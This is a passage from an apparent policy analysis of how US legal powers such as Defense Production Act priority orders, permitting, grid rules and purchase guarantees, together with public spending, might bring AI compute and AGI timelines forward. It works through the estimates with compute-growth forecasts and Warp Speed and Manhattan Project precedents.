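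Faster review brought vaccines forward at little cost and without taking anything from other users. One company told the GAO that it took three weeks to study its mid-stage trial data before starting the final trial, instead of the usual six months. Companies could also run trial phases at the same time. AI has no close equivalent, because American developers don't need a federal licence to train or release a model. Permits for power plants are the most similar obstacle.

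The government issued Warp Speed's priority orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it put its contracts ahead of others. The Act has two ratings, DO and the higher DX, and a contractor must pass its rating on to its own suppliers. The officer who led Warp Speed's manufacturing work compared the ratings to "head-of-the-line" privileges, according to DVIDS, the Defense Department's media service.

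Priority orders pushed back existing customers. One forced Catalent, which fills vials for drug companies, to break a contract with Horizon, the maker of a drug for thyroid eye disease. Pfizer at first refused a priority contract and agreed that the government would pay only for doses delivered after authorisation. Its vaccine was still the first authorised in the United States, a week before Moderna's. But Pfizer then ran short of materials, perhaps because its competitors had priority, and asked for a priority rating, which it received on 22 December 2020.

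N95 masks show the difference between redirecting supply and adding to it. According to GAO figures, priority orders sped up the delivery of more than 800 million masks, while expansion projects raised factory capacity by more than 50 million masks a month. At full output, the new capacity would produce another 800 million masks in 16 months and could keep producing them after that.

The American lead in vaccines didn't last. By the end of 2021 American plants had made 1 billion doses, compared with 1.6 billion in India and over 2.5 billion in the European Union. Bown suspects that priority contracts made shortages of materials worse, because suppliers couldn't charge more for priority orders and so had less reason to expand. The evidence is not conclusive, because the United States had enough vaccine for its own adults by spring and so also had less need to build more plants.

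### The powers available now

The times in this table are rough estimates of how soon each power could have a noticeable effect.

| Power | Shortage it could ease | How soon | Effect on total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | turbines, transformers and other equipment | weeks to months | moves it |
| Permits and federal land | power plants, pipelines and sites | months to two years | brings it forward |
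| Grid connection rules | electricity | months after the rules change | makes idle capacity usable |
| Visas | researchers and equipment installers | weeks to months | moves people, but can open a factory sooner |
| Purchase guarantees and shared risk | memory, packaging and grid equipment | two to five years | creates it |
| Export controls | chips and memory | months | moves it |
| Agreements with Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | wafers, memory and chipmaking tools | months for existing output, years for new factories | moves it, unless suppliers also build more |
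| Antitrust permission | compute and research effort | months | pooling moves compute; sharing results saves some |

Priority orders work fastest because they apply to goods that a factory is already making. If a company builds 10 turbines a year and has orders for 30, a new customer waits three years. With a priority order, the government could get three turbines within four months, but each of the 30 turbines already on order would arrive 3.6 months later. That delay adds up to nine turbine-years, exactly as much waiting as the government avoids. The order could still speed up AI if the delayed customers were not building for AI, but in 2026 many turbine customers were building data centers.

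The rules also limit how far priority orders can expand supply. Under the health department's version, which Warp Speed used, a company needs specific approval before it can use its priority rating for production equipment or plant expansion. A programme that wanted more capacity would have to request that approval separately.

Berg and Ho relied partly on the Act when they argued that electricity wouldn't hold back a national project. They calculated that the project's chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, and suggested taking power from nearby plants if one site had too little. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, where developers planned 4.5 gigawatts, the project would take another 2.9, or about 6% of the state's generating capacity. They expected residents to barely notice. Since then PJM, the regional grid operator, has fallen about 6.5 gigawatts short of its target for 2027–28. Taking 2.9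 gigawatts would widen that gap by nearly half.

The government also probably couldn't take the electricity as simply as they suggest, because Congress let the Act's authority to requisition property lapse in 1953. It would have to use its authority to allocate scarce goods instead. Under the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), officials who want to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that they can't otherwise meet defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. In December 2026, to set up its own priority orders for energy, the department issued this rule, which is too recent to have had any effect.

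A government can help AI companies add capacity sooner by speeding up permits and providing land. The White House's executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 2025) directed agencies to simplify environmental reviews and offer federal land for large data centers. That month the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. But a federal order can't remove an obstacle that a state controls, and the pipeline and air permit that held up Oracle's New Mexico campus both needed state approval.

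Changing the grid connection rules may be the cheapest way to get more electricity quickly. Other regulators could copy the flexible connections that Texas approved in June 2026. These connections could start within months, although grid companies would still need to install control equipment. With this flexibility, however, data centers can lose grid power in an emergency. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that a federal order in October 2026 allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to their back-up supplies if needed to prevent blackouts.

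Visas can help factories as well as laboratories. The GAO found that during the pandemic the State Department sped up visas for technicians who installed and tested foreign-made equipment. TSMC could have used similar help in Arizona, where a shortage of installers delayed its first factory. Immigration enforcement can delay factories too. In September 2025 officers detained about 475 people, most of them South Koreans, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Hyundai's chief executive expected a delay of at least two to three months.

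Purchase guarantees are the power most likely to create capacity, because the supplier doesn't bear the whole risk of a bust. In April 2026 President Trump declared transformers, substations and other grid equipment essential to national defense. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) authorised the energy secretary to buy such equipment, promise to buy it, or help pay for new production. These powers suit a transformer shortage, but Squire Patton Boggs' *President Trump Invokes DPA Title III for Fossil Fuel and Grid Expansion* notes that every use of them depends on money from Congress.

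Congress has provided $1 billion for use under the Defense Production Act until September 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that up to $50 million will go to a two-year project that should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. At that price, the whole fund would add nearly 6 gigawatts. But the same article reports that the Energy Department has set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal that would do nothing for American data centers. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidize industries they favor. A fund meant to speed up AI could also be diverted to favored industries.

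Export controls free supply for American buyers only while foreign buyers are using some of it. The controls of December 2024 freed high-bandwidth memory this way, but within a year American chip designers were taking nearly all of it. Diverting more through diplomacy with South Korea would mostly move memory from one American company to another. There are also no Chinese orders for ASML's EUV tools left to divert, because the Dutch government has kept the tools out of China since 2019 under American pressure.

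Some chipmaking capacity in Taiwan could still be shifted to AI chips, because phones and computers use part of TSMC's N3 output. But little of that capacity is likely to be left to shift by the end of 2027. An agreement that led TSMC to build more factories in total, and not just to move them to Arizona, would matter more after 2029.

The last power lets competitors cooperate. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can arrange voluntary agreements that protect companies from antitrust lawsuits. During the pandemic, one such agreement let companies share information on supply, capacity and prices, according to Law360's *How Defense Production Act May Affect Vaccine Supply Chain*. The GAO reports that the agreement produced a plan for distributing protective equipment. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said he wanted to use these agreements to let companies "essentially collude"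 on supply problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

AI developers could use a similar agreement to pool their chips, which would give one project far more compute but leave the total unchanged. Sharing research results could save some compute. If five developers each planned the same experiment on 10,000 chips, one could run it and the other four would have 40,000 chips between them free for other work. But even with legal permission, developers would have a strong commercial reason not to share, because their best results give them an advantage over the others.

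### Foreign suppliers, displaced buyers and courts

The War Production Board could direct almost every factory it needed because nearly all of them were in the United States. A modern AI programme would depend on TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML, which are based abroad. American law gives the US government some influence over ASML because ASML's tools contain American parts, such as the light source from San Diego. The government can use that influence to block a sale, but it can't order ASML to build more tools or Zeiss to polish mirrors faster.

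A priority order to Nvidia has the same weakness. It would give the government the next chips Nvidia receives from Taiwan, but Nvidia couldn't force TSMC to make extra ones. TSMC might agree to put the order first, particularly if Taiwan's government asked it to, but that would disappoint customers it has spent decades winning.

Buyers who lose their place in the queue will object, and they may be right. The War Production Board complained constantly that the Manhattan Project's late, urgent orders were delaying other war work. Bown and Bollyky (2021) found that during the pandemic, foreign critics could easily blame American priority contracts for shortages because the contracts were secret, even where they had probably done little harm. An order that took N3 chips from European or Japanese customers could provoke similar anger, including in Europe, where ASML and its suppliers are based.

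American courts can also stop a president. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has again tested the limits of government power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's response raised the possibility of using the Act against the company (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*).

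The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The rulings show that a developer may resist, and that the outcome can stay uncertain for months while the technology advances. They don't settle whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over a developer's research.

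People are harder to commandeer than equipment. The Defense Production Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government can't use it to order researchers to change jobs, the way officials moved the machinists in 1944. *Pentagon soll erwogen haben, Nvidia mit dem Defense Production Act zu Huangs…* (Dobler, 2026) relayed a Washington Post story that the Pentagon had considered using the Act to press Nvidia for the return of Jensen Huang. Even if the story is accurate, it's hard to see how the priority power could achieve this.

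### Powers that slow AI down

Governments also slow AI through their legal authority, sometimes deliberately. The European Union requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce serious risks. Indiana counties have frozen new data centers. A state could go further and require a licence for each large training run, or three months of safety tests before each release. Tests before release would delay customers' access but might not delay the next model, because the developer could train it in the meantime. Requiring a licence for training could delay both.

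Other restrictions slow AI as a side effect. In 2025 the Trump administration made it easier to get permits for data centers, and two months later it imposed the $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. A government that wanted AGI sooner could start by removing obstacles it created, which would cost very little. But a rule that slows AI may be worth keeping if it protects local air quality or gives safety researchers time to find a dangerous fault.

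Legal authority can also slow a project more reliably than it can speed one up. An agency can stop a project by refusing one permit, but to speed it up, the agency also needs equipment makers, builders, grid companies and often a state government to move faster.

### Does authority matter more than money?

The shortages of 2026 are a good reason for governments to use their legal authority. When suppliers have already sold their output, a government can use a priority order to go first and pay the ordinary price, instead of having to outbid other buyers. Faster vaccine trials and flexible grid connections show that a government can sometimes save months without buying much. Private companies already have plenty of money, but they can't change a visa rule or approve a power line.

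But the powers that create the most capacity also tend to cost the most. Operation Warp Speed could ask companies to produce vaccines before the trial results because it paid them to take the risk. A buyer with a priority order still has to pay for the goods. The Manhattan Project used its priority ratings to get equipment for plants that cost the public about $2 billion. Patel estimates that a finished gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion, 50 times the entire Defense Production Act fund of 2025.

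Several powers also work only if companies cooperate. Pfizer turned down a priority contract until it needed one, TSMC can refuse a rated order, and AI developers can decline to share their research. A government could offer companies money, protection from lawsuits or faster permits in return for their help. It would get more from such a bargain with a company that wanted the project to succeed than from ordering a reluctant company to take part.

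## Forecasts: how much time extra money could save

Pooling America's AI chips could bring a very large training run forward by about a year. Spending an extra $100 billion a year on chips would save between a few days and a month. Both figures come from converting compute into time and depend on how fast compute would have grown anyway.

### Where the two-year estimate comes from

Berg and Ho gave their imagined national project an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year for three years. They assumed that it would use all its chips for a single 100-day training run, and measured the run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform:

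0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar) × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the budget that goes on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30% more speed each year. An H100 provided 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its price, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The 0.4 is roughly the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in training. The final 2 is the speedup if the project stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. The budget would buy the equivalent of about 17 million H100s.

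For their second method, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American buyers and arrived at 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the results of the two methods. That run would be about 500 times as large as the one for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known when they wrote.

The claim that this would be two years early depends on how fast the largest training runs would grow without the project. OpenAI released GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, in March 2023. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year from there, they reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029, two years after the national project. But Epoch AI has since estimated growth at roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, private companies would reach that size in late 2028, and the project would gain only one year.

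### How much of the gain comes from money

Very little of the two-year gain comes from extra money, because the Apollo-sized budget is only 6% larger than the roughly $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend on AI hardware anyway. The table breaks down the gain, assuming fourfold growth each year.

| What the project changes | Effect on the largest run | Time gained |
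|---|---|---|
| Spends $244 billion a year instead of $230 billion | 6% larger | about 2 weeks |
| Pools the chips of separate companies | 4–5 times larger | about 1 year |
| Uses a larger share of the pool for one run | 3–4 times larger | 10–12 months |

The pooling estimate comes from Berg and Ho. The last row is roughly what remains, since runs that grow fourfold a year become 16 times as large in two years. Companies normally use most of their chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments, and the project would stop that work for 100 days.

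Even if a government only pooled existing chips, it would need money to compensate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for the revenue they would lose by turning customers away.

### The estimate's premises in late 2026

Private spending has passed the sum Berg and Ho assumed. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the hyperscalers alone expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, almost three times the project's yearly budget. Some of that pays for leases and power contracts for later years. Yet the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1/400 of the project's. Developers have become more secretive, so larger runs have probably taken place since. Even so, a gap this large shows that an Apollo-scale budget doesn't by itself lead to a training run as large as the project's.

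One developer may soon have as many chips as the national project. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its compute in each of the two previous years. Quadrupling for two more years would give it 27 million by the end of 2027. Its internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, which Epoch AI reads as perhaps 12, suggests closer to 20 million. If OpenAI kept half of these chips for customers and used the rest for one 100-day training run, it could reach 7–9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly half as much as the national project's run. OpenAI is unlikely to stop all its other research for such a run, but the project's advantage over a determined private company has shrunk.

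The power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho started from an H100 server that draws 10,200 watts for eight chips, and added 10% for cooling and other overheads. They then multiplied by 0.4, because chips reach 40% of their peak speed, and assumed that hardware would become 40% more energy-efficient each year. This gave 7.4 gigawatts for 27 million H100-equivalents. But a chip running at 40% of its peak speed usually draws far more than 40% of its maximum power, because it spends much of the remaining time moving data. Without the 0.4 multiplier, the estimate rises to 18.5 gigawatts.

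Figures for existing chips support the higher number. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the 15 million H100 equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 27 million would need at least 18 gigawatts. At OpenAI's rate of 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million, they would need about 30, though chips bought in 2026 and 2027 will be more efficient. A run that needed 18 gigawatts would use nearly as much power as all the data centers the United States is adding in 2026, so the project would almost certainly have to spread it across many sites.

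Training data might run short too. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum essay, calculates that a model with a common efficient design, trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would ideally learn from about 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023. The project's run would use four times as much compute and need roughly twice as many tokens. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, expects developers to make up the shortage with images, video and AI-generated text. That may work, but nobody has shown that such data would make a run of this size worthwhile.

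Extra money couldn't easily shorten the preparation for the final training run. Suppose the project first trained models with a hundredth and then a tenth of the final compute, to find faults before the full run. If each of the three runs took 100 days, with two months between runs to study the results, the sequence would last about 14 months, and a project that began training in January 2027 would finish in early 2028. The two smaller runs would use few of the project's chips, so a bigger budget would not make them much faster.

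Berg and Ho, who also left out price rises, noted that a war over Taiwan might finally persuade the United States to start a project. The government would then have the political support to spend heavily just as its main supply of chips was in danger.

### How long leading developers can outgrow the chip industry

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the most recent estimates of how many chips leading developers could have taken over from other users at the end of 2025.

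| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38–51% of the 12–16 million in operation worldwide. This fits Epoch AI's earlier judgment that the five probably used less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

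Pooling all five developers' chips would have given one project about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI had, and left the other developers with none. OpenAI's compute was quadrupling every year, so the project would have been about 11 months ahead of OpenAI's trend, close to Berg and Ho's estimate of a year.

The room would disappear quickly if all five kept quadrupling their compute. The dates below are when they would reach 80% of the world's supply.

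| Share at the end of 2025 | World compute triples each year | World compute grows 2.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | summer 2028 | summer 2027 |
| 51% | summer 2027 | end of 2026 |

They will probably slow down before then. Cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity to other customers for years to come, and the last chips will be the most expensive to get. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop once developers can no longer take chips from other kinds of companies, since they can keep training new models on the chips they have, and chips will keep improving. But from then on, a public purchase for one leading developer would mostly take chips from another leading developer rather than from social media companies.

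Individual training runs have even more room to grow. According to *AI in 2030*, a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute in 2025. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year while the total grows 2.3-fold, the largest run would need a fifth of the world's chips by late 2028. On that trend, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 5%. A national project that used a fifth at that time could do a run about four times as large, which would put it about a year ahead. This also shows why concentrating chips matters much more in these forecasts than increasing the budget.

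### Why larger buildouts take longer

A developer that needs more computing power than existing chips can provide has to wait for new data centers, and eventually for new factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait.

| A developer's investment in compute | What it must do | Estimated lead time |
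|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | build a new leading-edge factory | 4–5 years |

The argument also depends on investors being cautious. They would rather see what one expansion earns before paying for the next than risk a thousandfold increase at once, so any delay pushes back all the later expansions.

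OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would own or rent a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. A simple version of the calculation gives late 2034, assuming the first 2.2-fold step takes a year and each later step takes four months longer than the one before. If each step adds only two months, the date is late 2032. Epoch AI considers a smaller delay plausible, because the table's lead times are rough and some builders are much faster than average.

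Events since then have weakened the part about investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders then committed nearly $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged, without waiting to see what a smaller expansion earned. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips, and $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment.

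Private guarantees made these loans cheaper. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%. The difference overstates the value of the guarantee, because the lenders without one are also repaid last. A government guarantee for Anthropic in early 2026 would mostly have done what Broadcom was already willing to do.

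The record for the largest single AI data center also kept doubling every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI. This isn't strong evidence against a later slowdown, because these sites took one to three years to build, and the four- to five-year wait for new factories should matter mainly towards 2030.

If the argument is right, a government could save the most time by paying for the next expansion before the results of the last one are in. If investors would otherwise not have approved new chip factories until 2029, a government guarantee in 2027 would bring the factories' chips forward by up to two years. It would not affect compute in 2027 or 2028.

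### From extra chips to time saved

When compute is growing quickly, a small lasting increase saves little time. If it grows by a factor G each year, and a policy makes it larger by a fraction x from then on, the time gained in years is

ln(1 + x) ÷ ln G

New AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a lasting 10% increase in it puts it about five weeks ahead of schedule (ln 1.1 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.10 years). The table applies this calculation to public spending on top of $1,000 billion of private spending, using the spending formula from the theory section to allow for higher prices.

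| Supply elasticity | $100 billion a year: extra chips | Time gained | $244 billion a year: extra chips | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (first year) | 0.9% | about 3 days | 2.0% | 8 days |
| 1 (after about three years) | 4.9% | 19 days | 11.5% | 6 weeks |
| 3 (long run) | 7.4% | 4 weeks | 17.8% | 9 weeks |

An Apollo-sized budget spent on chips, without any pooling, would save about a week at first and about two months in the long run.

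The calculation assumes that the government keeps spending, that private buyers don't change their budgets, and that the extra chips do the same mix of work as existing ones. If the government used all its chips for AGI research and most of the displaced users were making videos, AGI research would gain more than calculated. If the government displaced Anthropic or OpenAI, the gain could be close to zero or negative.

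The formula also overstates the effect in the first years, because a 10% rise in chip production doesn't immediately make the world's stock of chips 10% larger. When production grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of existing chips are less than a year old. After one year of 10% higher production, the stock is only 6% larger, which saves about three weeks. After two years it is about 8% larger.

Extra chips save more time when compute is growing more slowly. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training systems have been growing 3.55-fold a year mainly because companies keep spending more on them. Successors to a system that cost $4–5 billion in 2024 would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If investors refuse to pay for the $770 billion system, growth falls to about 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chips become more cost-effective. At that rate, a 10% increase in compute saves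 about 15 weeks instead of five.

In that situation, a government could make a large difference. Suppose private budgets stopped rising at $140 billion for one training system, and the state paid for another year of growth at the old rate. The next system would cost about $330 billion and have 2.35 times the compute that private money alone would have bought. With compute growing only 1.4-fold a year, private developers would need another two and a half years to catch up. The extra $190 billion would have this effect only if chipmakers had spare capacity, which is much more likely after a slump in private demand than during a boom.

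One reply to the essay suggests that if budgets stopped rising, chip designers would cut their profit margins, so compute would become cheaper and growth would slow less. It also gives a low-confidence estimate that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if developers added no more compute or staff, because they would learn to use what they had more efficiently. Extra compute probably also takes time to have its full effect, because developers must first redesign their experiments and training runs to use it.

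### How much AGI forecasts depend on compute

Extra compute leads to AGI sooner only if it leads to better AI. Forecasters disagree about how much extra compute improves AI compared with better algorithms, which let developers get the same results from fewer chips.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give compute the largest role in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. In their forecasting model, compute improves AI directly through larger training runs and indirectly through experiments that lead to better algorithms. They concluded that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons, because time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates. If slower compute growth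 didn't also slow hiring, the growth rate of time horizons would fall by about 45% instead.

Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at the old rate. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. A slowdown delays harder milestones more because a larger share of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

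By the same reasoning, small additions to compute save little time. Time horizons and compute had grown at nearly the same rate, so 10% more compute should make the time horizon about 10% longer. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled every seven months, and at that pace a 10% gain saves about four weeks. At METR's November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, it saves about two weeks.

The faster doubling is also a reason to doubt the model. If time horizons followed compute, compute would have had to grow nearly 15-fold a year instead of fourfold, and nothing in chip sales or developers' spending suggests that it did. METR's new tasks differ from the old ones, which may explain part of the change, but better algorithms and help from AI systems probably contributed too. Whitfill and colleagues also tested their assumption on only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and explicitly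 excluded a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI without extra compute.

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) gives algorithms more weight. It assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that algorithms were becoming 5 times as efficient each year at the start of 2026. Together these raise "effective compute" 13-fold a year, and compute accounts for a little over a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale. A 10% increase in chips would then save about two weeks, plus any time saved by using the extra chips to find better algorithms.

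Kwa's median forecast for automating 99% of AI research is around 2032. When he varied his assumptions, the date depended most on how quickly better algorithms become harder to find and on how much automation each improvement brings. The balance between labor and compute in research mattered less, because both were growing fast. His parameters were educated guesses and he spent about 15 hours on the model, so its exact dates deserve little confidence. But the main uncertainties are about algorithms and automation, and buying chips does little to resolve them.

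Algorithms and compute are hard to separate, however, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. Leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than that, so they can run more of these experiments each year. If their compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, they could run fewer, and extra public compute would then help with algorithms as well as training runs.

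The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly attributes most of the progress towards AGI to software in the majority of its simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The group's forecasts have shifted by far more time than a chip purchase could plausibly save. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

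In August 2026 the group added a simpler method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It starts from the guess that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working unaided. It assumes that the gain doubles every five months, and it counts coding as fully automated when programmers would be 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months instead, as Anthropic's employee surveys suggest after one correction, the date is November 2027. Shortening the guessed doubling time by six weeks therefore moves the forecast six months earlier, about as much as a lasting 60% increase in chip production would at the current rate of growth.

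Models in which money buys compute almost at once greatly overstate the role of money. Epoch AI's GATE, a model of AI and the whole economy, predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. But *Announcing GATE* warns that the default version immediately puts 20% of the world's output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. The model doesn't represent in any detail the years it takes to build factories and power plants, so a government can't use it to estimate what a dollar spent in 2027 would achieve by 2029.

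None of these models establishes how much compute AGI requires. *AI in 2030* says that compute trends can't be used to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, partly because nobody knows which of AI's current weaknesses larger runs will fix. If AGI needs a new idea, being five weeks ahead on compute might save no time, or it might save much more than five weeks if the idea came from an experiment that a developer could not otherwise have run.

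Extra compute may become more valuable once AI can do most of the coding, which the AI Futures Project's median forecasts put around 2027 or 2028. The project expects developers to have plenty of automated programmers by then but too few chips to test their work. If a government paid for a chip factory in 2027, the chips would arrive at least two years later and would speed up AGI only if these forecasts turned out to be too early.
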